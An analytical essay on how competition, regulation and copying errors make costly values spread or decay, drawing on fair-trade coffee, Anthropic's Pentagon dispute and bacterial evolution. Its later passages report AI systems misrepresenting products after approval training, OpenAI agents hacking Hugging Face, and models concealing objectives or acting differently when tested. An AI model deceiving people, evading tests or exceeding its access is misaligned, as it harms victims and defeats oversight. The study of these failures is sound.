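A value that reduces growth by 1% a round spreads if it attracts customers who raise growth by 1.5%, as long as a rival without that value doesn't attract the same customers.

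### How many buyers have to pay more

Suppose a product without the value sells for $100, and adding the value raises the cost of serving each buyer by *k* dollars. A share *q* of buyers would pay up to *m* dollars more for the value, and the rest would pay nothing extra.

The value disappears if *m* is less than *k*, because no buyer's premium covers the expense. If *m* is greater, a firm can make money from the buyers who care. The value can spread through the whole market if *qm*, the premium averaged over all buyers, also exceeds *k*. The firm then charges the caring buyers more, sells the same product to everyone else for $100, and earns more than its lean rival.

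| Share who would pay extra (*q*) | Premium (*m*) | Average premium per buyer (*qm*) | Result if the value costs $2 per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $10 | $3.00 | Can spread to the whole market |
| 10% | $10 | $1.00 | Survives in a niche of up to 10% |
| 50% | $1 | $0.50 | Disappears |

In the second row, a firm that served everyone would earn $1 less per buyer than its lean rival. If the rival reinvests a profit of $20 per buyer and grows by 10% a year, the firm would grow by 9.5%, so it would shrink relative to the rival by about 0.45% a year. If the firm serves only the buyers who care about the value, it earns up to $8 more on each of them than the rival would, and its share can stay near 10% instead of falling towards zero.

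A niche also has to be large enough to cover any fixed expense. If training a value into a model costs $40 million, a firm that earns a margin of $8 per buyer needs five million buyers who care about that value to break even. That is 5% of a market of 100 million buyers, but half of a market of 10 million.

Spreading to the whole market is harder than it looks in the table. A second firm with the same value could sell to the caring buyers at $103, leaving the first firm with only the buyers who pay nothing extra. The first firm might also save money by selling those buyers a lean version. An AI developer can do this much more easily if the value is in a separate filter than if it is in the model's weights.

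### What shoppers paid for fair-trade coffee

In a 2006 survey, more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for fair-trade coffee, which guarantees farmers a minimum price or a premium over the market price. People may give such answers to look generous. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, by Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, reports two experiments on what shoppers actually do, run in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009.

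In the first experiment, each store put a Fair Trade label on its two best-selling certified coffees for four weeks, and a similar label with only the brand name for another four. Half the stores used the labels in the opposite order. The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two coffees by about 10%. When Hainmueller and colleagues wrote up the results, the farmers' premium was 20 cents a pound. If we ignore licence fees and the weight that coffee loses in roasting, a seller who paid that premium for a 10% rise in sales would make more profit if it had earned over $2.20 a pound before the premium. The coffees sold for $11 to $12 a pound. A company that also sold unlabelled coffee would gain less, because some buyers switched to the labelled coffees. Sales of an unlabelled French roast fell by about 9%, and total sales of loose coffee beans rose by only 1.6%, which could be due to chance.

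In the second experiment, both coffees cost a dollar more and carried a label that linked the increase to fair trade. Sales of the French roast did not fall when its price went from $11.99 to $12.99. Sales of the cheaper blend fell by 30% when its price went from $10.99 to $11.99, so its revenue fell by about 24%. Many of its buyers seem to have switched to the one other coffee that still cost $10.99.

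Without a fair-trade message, a 1% change in price had usually changed sales of these coffees by about 4%, so the French roast might have been expected to lose about a third of its sales. The label therefore seems to have protected its sales, though the estimate is uncertain enough that they could have fallen by up to 13%. One group of shoppers accepted an 8% premium for fair trade, but another group in the same aisle did not accept 9%, and differences like this confine a value to a niche.

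### What Anthropic lost and gained by refusing the Pentagon

The closest thing to such an experiment in AI began in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a risk to national security.

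Anthropic lost a $200 million contract (Minevich, *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, 2026), equal to about 1.2% of the $16.3 billion it took in during the first half of 2026. But the designation also affected other customers, because no one who does business with the US military can do business with Anthropic (Semafor, *Downloads of Anthropic's Claude surge after Pentagon spat*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company was losing big partnerships with defence contractors. Scott Alexander estimated that defence contracts made up perhaps 5% of Anthropic's business (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic's popularity surges amid Pentagon rift*, 2026).

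Consumers, by contrast, favored Anthropic. Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic told Fortune that more than a million people a day were signing up in the first week of March. Many people also uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Defense Department.

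At $20 a month, about 830,000 people would have to subscribe for a year to bring in $200 million. That is 12% of the seven million sign-ups, and a larger share if we exclude people who would have signed up anyway. Replacing 5% of the company's business would take far more subscribers. Some of the surge also came from publicity that most scruples don't get. Millions of people learned about this one through a public quarrel with the president, and they would never have found it in a contract.

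The longer-run effect is harder to measure. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions". Nolan adds that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Yet Anthropic's share of business spending on models rose from 40% to 55% in a year. The refusal did not stop its growth, but the quality of its coding models alone could explain the rise.

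Prices are also weak evidence of what buyers pay for safety. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that new Chinese models offer many of the same capabilities as Claude or GPT at a fraction of the price. Businesses that keep buying the American models pay much more, but they are paying for better performance, reliability and data security as well as, perhaps, the developer's values.

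### Fines and lawsuits

A regulator can reward a value by punishing companies that lack it. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that considers only fines will accept an overhead up to

largest overhead = fine × reduction in the yearly chance of a fine

| Reduction in the chance of a maximum fine | Largest overhead it justifies |
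|---|---|
| 1 percentage point a year | 0.03% of turnover |
| 10 points | 0.3% |
| 33 points | 1% |
| 100 points | 3% |

An overhead of 1% of turnover therefore makes sense only if skipping it would bring the maximum fine about once every three years. The threat is even weaker for a fast-growing developer, because the Act bases the fine on the previous year's turnover. If turnover has since tripled, the maximum fine is 1% of the current figure. The threat is greater for small companies. For one with a turnover of €50 million, a €15 million fine is 30% of turnover, so cutting the chance of the fine by ten percentage points justifies an overhead of 3%.

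American states are using lawsuits, where the amounts are less predictable. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, less than four months after the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The state had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, put growth ahead of safety, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

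California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Giving up profits is a weak deterrent unless the state nearly always wins. If a company saves $100 million by skipping a safeguard and has a one in four chance of losing in court, it expects to hand back only $25 million. The penalty would have to be $400 million to remove the incentive to skip the safeguard.

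Penalties charged per violation can add up to that level. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). With OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion by August, 40,000 violations at the maximum penalty would cost about as much as a 1% overhead for a year. The number of violations could vary widely depending on what a court counts as one.

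An order to change practices works differently. If a law requires every competitor to adopt the same safeguard and all of them comply, no rival operates without it, so the cost *s* falls to zero however expensive the safeguard is. If a court imposes the safeguard on only one company, that company bears an expense its rivals avoid. OpenAI's spokesperson made a similar complaint to Boone, saying that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

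Lawsuits can also help put a company out of business. Character.AI, which offered AI companions, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after families sued it over the deaths of young users. Legal expenses and lost trust probably hurt the company, but competition from general-purpose assistants and the expense of running a service that many people used for free may have hurt it too. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence of how heavily the market penalizes unsafe products, just as the closure of discriminating employers could partly reflect bad management.

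### Insurers, government buyers and trading partners

An insurer benefits when its clients are careful. Suppose a safeguard lowers a developer's yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected payout falls by $10 million a year, so it can cut the developer's premium by nearly that much. The developer will adopt the safeguard if it costs less than the discount.

This works only for accidents that someone can insure. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that for a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity. The developer cannot pay for such a disaster either. If a developer with $100 billion in assets causes $1 trillion of harm, bankruptcy limits its loss to a tenth of the damage, so it has at most a tenth of the financial incentive to prevent the disaster. Insurance and liability therefore reward preventing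 ordinary accidents much better than preventing the worst ones.

Government buyers can set conditions that a supplier must meet to sell to them, so even a value that burdens the supplier only slightly can decide a whole contract. But the buyer may oppose the value. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon saw a supplier with firm limits as less reliable, and the majority held that it "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

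Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a judge in California had reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation in August, calling it "unlawful retaliation". Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The outcome affects how far a government can extend its preferences to the rest of the market. If the government can keep military contractors away from Anthropic as well as refuse to buy from it, the same scruple costs Anthropic several times as much as losing the government alone as a customer.

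Businesses will have to decide whether to trust AI agents that act for someone else. Suppose a business gains $10 from a deal with an honest agent and loses $90 on a deal with one that cheats. If it can't tell them apart, it will deal with all of them as long as fewer than one in ten cheat, and with none of them otherwise. In either case it treats honest agents the same as cheats, so they get no reward for honesty.

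Now suppose that for $1 the business can check an agent's record and reliably identify the cheats. Checking is worth the money if more than about 1.1% of agents cheat, because cheats would then cost the business more than $1 per unchecked deal on average. While the business checks, honest agents get deals that cheats don't, so their share grows. Once cheats fall below 1.1%, the business saves money by not checking, and cheating pays again. Self-interested partners can therefore keep dishonest agents rare, but they have no reason to pay for eliminating them.

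### Rewards for the appearance of a value

In all these cases, outsiders can reward only what they can observe. Hainmueller and colleagues explain that coffee buyers can see the price before they pay and judge the taste afterwards, but can't tell even after drinking the coffee how the farmer was treated. Economists call such a property a *credence attribute*. A producer who treats farmers well can say so, but a competitor can make the same claim without the expense of treating them well. In simple models, the cheaper producer then drives the honest one out of the market.

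Customers can mostly judge an AI model's reliability by using it, but its honesty when no one is checking is a credence attribute, one they can't verify even after use. Suppose real honesty costs one developer 1% a round and a convincing imitation costs another 0.2%. If customers can't tell the difference, both developers get the same reward, and the imitator gains about 0.8% a round on the honest one. A larger reward doesn't close this gap, because both developers receive it.

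El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an AI model learns from an audience's approval. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each task, a model wrote competing messages about 1,024 items. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different biography, chose the message they preferred and gave their reasons. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the messages the majority chose and, in one version of the method, to predict the audience's reasons too.

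They then tested the models on new items, using GPT-4o to compare each message with the original description and flag misrepresentation or disinformation. The table shows the results for the version that also used the audience's reasons.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
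| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou also showed human participants pairs of Llama's product descriptions, and they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result.

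The experiment does not show that the falsehoods persuaded them. In Llama's sales pitches, the share with a flagged claim rose by 0.3 percentage points while the win rate rose by 5.9. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, these pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the improvement. For Qwen's social media posts, additional flagged posts could explain at most about 40% of the improvement. Most of the increase in Llama's win rate must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, and the falsehoods may have spread with it as a passenger mutation spreads with a useful one.

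The simulated audience also could not punish lies. It saw the messages but not the facts behind them, and no one returned a product or remembered a seller who had cheated them. El and Zou's setting therefore resembles a market with credence attributes and no enforcement. They call for stronger governance and wider testing for harmful behaviour during training.

Liability could make a large difference in such a market, because a single false claim gains the seller little. If a sale brings a profit of $10, one false pitch can earn at most $10. A $10,000 penalty per violation, the maximum Florida seeks from OpenAI, would outweigh that gain if the seller had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying it. A seller facing such a penalty would do better to keep the lively writing and remove the false claims.

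Audits can have the same effect on an imitator. If an exposed imitator loses 20% of its business, auditors must expose more than 4% of imitators per round to outweigh the 0.8% advantage over the honest developer. Hainmueller and colleagues note that an independent certifier can in effect turn a quality that buyers cannot check themselves into one they see on the label. Fair-trade coffee certifiers inspect producers, examine contracts and track the goods to the traders and retailers who receive them.

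Inspecting an AI model is harder than inspecting a coffee farm, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. In the prospectus that Nolan describes, Anthropic acknowledges that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. An auditor would miss small differences in behaviour for the same statistical reasons that a developer does. Even large differences can go unnoticed for a time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, yet OpenAI has told California that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it, days later.

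## How values decay when nothing selects for them

If outsiders can't observe a value and it costs almost nothing, competition neither rewards nor punishes it. The value can still decay, because copying isn't always accurate and selection doesn't remove the bad copies. Suppose a company's AI agents follow a rule against reading customers' private messages, and no customer can tell whether the agents follow it. If an update accidentally weakens the rule, sales stay the same and the company has no commercial reason to withdraw the update.

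Biologists say a trait is under *relaxed selection* when it no longer affects success enough for selection to maintain it. Whether the trait persists then depends on how often copying errors destroy it and how often they restore it.

### How large a benefit a value needs

Let *u* be the chance per round that a competitor loses the value, and *v* the chance that a competitor without it regains it. Let *b* be the value's net benefit, which is the growth it adds per round minus the growth it costs. In a population of *N*, losses arise *Nu* times per round, and by Kimura's formula each has a chance of about 2*b*/(e^(2*Nb*) − 1) of taking over. Once the value is gone, recoveries arise *Nv* times per round, and each has a chance of about 2*b*/(1 − e^(−2*Nb*)). Dividing one rate by the other gives

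long-run odds of absence to presence = (*u*/*v*) × e^(−2*Nb*)

If a value has no net benefit, how often it is present depends only on the rates at which errors remove and restore it, not on the population size. A value that competitors lose 100 times as easily as they regain it will be absent 99% of the time. To be present half of the time, it needs a net benefit of ln(*u*/*v*)/(2*N*) per round, where *u* is the rate of loss, *v* is the rate of regain and *N* is the population size. In a population of 50, that is about 4.6% per round.

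| Effective population size | Loss 10 times likelier than regain | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.2% | 14% | 22% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.12% | 0.23% | 0.35% |

The rough estimate for AI developers selling to businesses was 16. Chance there keeps selection from eliminating a value with a 1% cost, and also from preserving one with a 1% benefit.

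The ratio of losses to recoveries can matter far more than the cost. Of a thousand values that each cost 0.01%, a population of 1,000 would hold about 450 if losses and recoveries were equally common, but about eight if losses were 100 times as common. In the second case, it would hold only ten even if the values cost nothing.

A ratio of 100 is an illustration, but losses are probably more common than recoveries, because there are more ways to damage a working trait than to repair a broken one. In the mutation-accumulation experiments that *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* reviews, most mutations appear to change fitness by less than 1%, and almost all of those changes are harmful. A developer can lose a principle by leaving one paragraph out of a document. Regaining it requires someone to notice that it is missing, write it again and train a model to follow it.

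A population may take a very long time to lose a value. If each competitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of losing a value that gives it no net benefit, the population takes 1,000 rounds on average to lose it, whatever the population's size. In a population of 50, a 1% net benefit extends this to about 1,700 rounds, and a 4.6% net benefit extends it to about 21,000.

These calculations assume that errors are rare enough for one variant to take over before the next arises. In a large population, many competitors lose the value in every round, and selection has to remove them as fast as they appear. If the benefit of the value, *b*, is larger than the rate at which it is lost, *u*, the share of competitors without it settles at about *u*/*b*. With a benefit of 1% and a loss rate of 0.1%, that share is about 10%. If *u* is larger than *b*, the value dies out no matter how large the population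 is.

Values that matter only on rare occasions are at risk even when they are worth having. A precaution that prevents a 20% loss once in 500 rounds has an average benefit of about 0.04% a round. If each competitor has a 0.1% chance per round of abandoning the precaution by accident, accidents will remove it faster than selection can restore it.

### Unused functions in bacteria

When a trait disappears in nature, selection may have removed it because it reduced fitness, or mutations may have destroyed it while it made no difference to fitness. Selection tends to remove the same trait from many separate populations, and does so fastest while they are adapting quickly. Decay by mutation is slower, varies more between populations, and speeds up when the mutation rate rises.

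Biologists have used these differences to interpret an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988. His laboratory grows twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks where glucose is the only food they could originally use. Each day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where it grows for between six and seven generations. Since the experiment began, the bacteria have had little or no use for their ability to live on other foods.

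Cooper and Lenski (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, tested how well evolving bacterial populations could process 93 substances at several points during their first 20,000 generations. On average, the populations could use fewer substances than their ancestors, though they rarely lost a function completely. Most of the losses came early, when useful mutations were spreading fastest. Three populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the rest, but they had not lost significantly more functions. Cooper and Lenski therefore attributed most of the decline to selection, theorizing that mutations that helped on glucose did harm on other substances.

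Fourteen years later, Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found a fault in the test, which used a dye to measure respiration. By that measure, the bacteria had become worse even at using glucose, though they grew much faster on it than their ancestors did. When Leiby and Marx measured growth directly, they found 165 cases at 20,000 generations in which a strain grew faster than its ancestor on a particular food and 99 in which it grew more slowly. At 50,000 generations, there were 119 gains and 167 losses.

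The strains with high mutation rates accounted for most of the losses. Five of these seven strains grew more slowly than their ancestors, or not at all, on almost every other food. The strains with normal mutation rates had 80 gains and 52 losses. Leiby and Marx concluded that mutational decay was the main cause of the decline.

A further test supported this explanation. Many random mutations make proteins less stable, and lower temperatures can partly compensate. When Leiby and Marx cooled the strains from 37°C to 30°C, the high-mutation strains regained growth in 35 of the 61 cases where they had lost it completely, while the other strains regained it in 6 of 23.

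In *The Origins of Specialization* (2014), Cooper accepted that the dye test was a poor guide to growth and that mutational decay had become clear by 50,000 generations, but he still thought selection caused some early losses. At the original rate of about one mutation per genome every 1,000 generations, a lineage would have collected only about twenty mutations in 20,000 generations, too few to explain many parallel losses.

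Selection and mutation can also work together. All twelve populations lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. Cooper's dissertation traced this to an unstable stretch of DNA that made the loss unusually frequent. The loss also gave a small advantage on glucose and spread by hitchhiking with more useful mutations.

The normal strains kept many of the functions that decayed in the others. Accurate copying can preserve an ability for tens of thousands of generations with little help from selection. But some of these functions may have had some use, because the bacteria excrete acetate and dead cells leak other nutrients. Cooper also points out that some of the reactions that break down food share chemical intermediates with the reactions that build new cells, so selection on one can preserve the other. An AI's honesty might get similar protection if it depended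 on the same mechanisms as accurate reporting of test results, which customers check every day, but a rule for emergencies that never arise would have no such protection.

### The cost of using a trait and the cost of storing it

The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can survive starvation by turning into a spore. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon estimate in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* (2026) that forming a spore and reviving it takes about 10% of a cell's total energy budget. When food is plentiful, a cell that forms a spore wastes much of this energy, and selection quickly reduces spore production. In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis* (2025), Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues moved cultures to fresh medium eleven times, and spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer. The separate cultures changed in parallel,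 as one would expect under selection.

A cell that never uses its spore genes still has to copy them whenever it divides. This costs very little, and Karakoç and colleagues cite models in which mutation alone would take about 100 million generations to destroy the ability. But they calculate that deletions can remove the genes sooner. In this species, deletions are only about a third as common as single-letter changes, which save the cell almost nothing. A deletion that saves the cell a fraction *s* of its growth becomes fixed more often than a neutral change if

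(deletion rate / substitution rate) × 2*Ns*/(1 − e^(−2*Ns*)) > 1

With the measured rates, 2*Ns* has to exceed about 2.6, so the saving, *s*, has to exceed about 1.3/*N*. Karakoç and colleagues find that deleting about 1,000 DNA letters, roughly the length of one gene, saves enough. Natural populations of *Bacillus* are so large that selection can act on even the disadvantage of storing an unused gene.

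Experiments have not found one cause that explains every lost trait. Maughan, Callicotte and colleagues (2006), in *The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis*, grew the bacterium in two environments. Every population lost the ability to grow on a minimal medium, where cells must make most of their own components. The results suggested selection as the cause in one environment and were inconclusive in the other. In a 2007 analysis of sporulation, the same group found that mutational decay alone could explain its loss in four of five populations, and found evidence that selection had contributed in the fifth.

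An AI that stores an instruction to act on a value later is like an organism that carries the genes for making spores without making any. The colonists in Carl Shulman's example postpone happiness until they reach the last galaxy, which avoids nearly all of the competitive disadvantage of acting on their values. But their instruction goes unused for billions of years, so its survival depends on how accurately each probe copies it.

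### Why cavefish are blind

The Mexican cavefish has lost its eyes, while fish of the same species in nearby rivers can see. One school of biologists, led by Horst Wilkens, holds that mutations broke the genes for eyes once darkness had made sight useless. Others argue that selection favoured blindness, because eyes and the brain tissue that serves them use a lot of energy.

Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, review the evidence on why cavefish lose their eyes. Cavefish embryos begin to form eyes, which later degenerate, so blindness probably saves little energy during development. Measurements of eye tissue's metabolism suggest that adults save substantial energy by not maintaining it. Selection may also have acted indirectly, because a change in development that improves feeding in the dark also damages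 the eyes. Culver and colleagues think that selection and neutral mutation probably both contributed, and complain that researchers usually test for only one of them.

Migration makes the purely neutral explanation harder to accept, because sighted fish from the rivers keep entering many caves and bringing in working genes. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* (Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) models a cave where mutation breaks a gene for sight with probability *u* per generation and a fraction *m* of adults come from outside. Without selection, the share of broken copies settles at about *u*/(*m* + *u*) if they are very rare in the rivers. At a mutation rate of one in a million, more than about one immigrant per million adults keeps most copies working. Cartwright and colleagues estimate that blindness needs an advantage of at least 0.5% per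 generation, and perhaps as much as 50%, to evolve in this species.

The pattern is less uniform in cavefish from the eastern United States. According to *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes*, one lineage of the Southern Cavefish has 13 broken genes related to light, while another has 25, or 40% of the genes examined. Random decay would produce such differences, but selection for blindness might too, if breaking any of several genes has the same effect on the eye.

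### Fine-tuning and agents that update themselves

AI models change mainly when someone trains them further. Studies in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly found that fine-tuning a model on harmless material can make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. The same weights contribute to many behaviours, so adjusting them for one task can damage another. If the new examples include no dangerous requests, the damage doesn't raise the training loss, so there is no pressure on the optimiser to repair it.

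Neglect may not be the only cause of these results. Most fine-tuning examples pair a request with a helpful answer, so they also reward compliance. Developers could test for this by borrowing the biologists' method and repeating the training with different data and random settings. If every run weakened the same refusals, the examples were probably selecting against them, whereas neglect would be the more likely explanation if the damaged behaviours varied from run to run.

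Researchers report similar losses of caution in agents that update themselves, for example by saving lessons from past tasks or by training on their own successes. If an agent saves only what helped it finish a task, it will collect many examples of going ahead and few of stopping. The agent can then become less cautious even if nobody objects to caution and every note it saves is accurate.

If the 15% rate of licence changes that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face applied independently at every step of a family tree, only 44% of lines would have kept the original licence through all five of their first steps. Many of the changes they found must have been deliberate, since people choose licences. The shrinking documentation about uses and risks is a better parallel to an unused trait, because a model runs equally well without it. But some of it may have shrunk because developers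 left out what readers could find on the parent model's page.

### Hanson on human cultures

Robin Hanson expects competition to shape space colonists severely, but he worries that it now shapes human cultures too little. For most of history, he argues, people lived in thousands of small cultures, many of them close to starvation. War, famine and disease eliminated cultures that adopted harmful habits, and their neighbours took over the land. In recent centuries, trade and communication have merged many cultures into a few large ones, while wealth and peace have allowed badly adapted cultures to survive. Values have also begun to change faster. Hanson concludes that many of the changes are likely to be harmful. His main example is birth rates, which in most rich countries are too low to maintain the population.

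In the formula, *N* has fallen and *u* has risen. If harmful changes are 100 times as common as helpful ones, a habit needs a benefit of 0.023% a round for selection among 10,000 cultures to keep it present half of the time. Among ten cultures, it would need a benefit of about 23%.

One reply is that selection on birth rates is still strong. The Amish, a religious group in North America with large families, double in number about every twenty years. If a group growing at that rate began as 0.1% of an otherwise constant population, and all its children remained members, it would be half of the total in about 200 years. Hanson accepts that such groups may eventually predominate, but he worries that they could replace the present culture along with much that people value in it, such as free inquiry. Selection could therefore correct low birth rates without preserving those values.

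Another reply is that changes in values need not be errors. People abandoned slavery partly because others persuaded them that it was wrong, whereas genetic mutations don't arise through persuasion. If argument tends to improve values, a culture can get better without competition. Hanson can answer that persuasive ideas are not always good for the societies that adopt them, and that most spread before anyone tests them. The disagreement is partly about what counts as decay, since a culture's members can be right to give up a value that helps it survive.

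### Exact copying, testing and retraining

Computers can copy a file far more accurately than a cell copies its genes. An operator can compare a short digital fingerprint of the copy with that of the original, and make a new copy if they differ. The operator can also keep three separate copies and correct each bit to match the majority. If a bit has a one in a million chance of changing between checks, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion. So for a value stored in a model's weights, *u* is practically zero as long as people run the same file, and the value needs no benefit to survive.

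Regular testing helps when the weights or notes do change, because it makes a lost value more likely to be recovered. Suppose agents lose an unrewarded value 1% of the time per round and regain it by accident 0.01% of the time. In the long run, 99% of them will lack it. If a developer's tests find and repair half of the agents that lack the value each round, only about 2% will lack it in the long run. This works even if the market neither rewards nor penalizes the value, as long as the developer will pay for the tests.

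The developer also has to compare each version with the original. A test of 1,000 questions can reliably detect a drop of about 3.5 percentage points. If a model's honesty score falls by half a point with every update, a comparison with the previous version will usually miss the change, but after seven updates a comparison with the original will usually find it.

Operators can also replace some agents with fresh copies of the original, which act like the sighted fish that enter the caves. If 0.1% of agents lose a value each round and the operator replaces 1% of all agents each round, about 9% will lack the value in the long run. Replacing 10% reduces that to about 1%. Replacing an agent also discards any useful lessons it has saved, unless someone checks them and transfers them separately.

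Retraining can prevent this decay. If a developer mixes examples of justified refusal into every round of fine-tuning, any weakening of those refusals raises the training loss, and the optimiser corrects it. Training then selects for the value even if the market does not. But the examples protect only the behaviour they cover, so a model could keep refusing the requests in the training set while becoming less cautious about requests that no one thought to include.

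### Passing values to a new model

Exact copying protects a value only while the developer keeps the old model. A new base model usually starts from random weights, so it does not inherit its predecessor's values as a copy would. Instead, the developer passes on written principles, training examples and methods of grading answers. The developer can copy all of these without error and still produce a model with different values, because the new model may learn a different rule that fits the same examples.

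For instance, a thousand examples of honest answers may fit both "never deceive anyone" and "never deceive anyone who might check". If the old model learned the first rule and the new one learns the second, the loss happens in training and no file has changed, so a digital fingerprint can't detect it.

Small losses of this kind add up if each model learns its values only from the one before. If every transfer preserves 95% of the values, about 36% will remain after twenty generations. Keeping 90% for that long would require each transfer to preserve about 99.5%. Using an old model to write examples and grade its successor may improve the transfer, but it can also pass on the old model's mistakes.

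A developer can keep much of this loss from accumulating by training and testing every new model against the original principles and examples. If each transfer from the originals preserves 95% of the values, the twentieth model has about as many of them as the first, though it may lack different ones. This method also prevents the developer from gradually improving the values, so people would need a way to revise the originals deliberately. They would also need to keep the reasons for each principle, because otherwise a later developer who sees no measurable benefit from one may delete it as a mistake.
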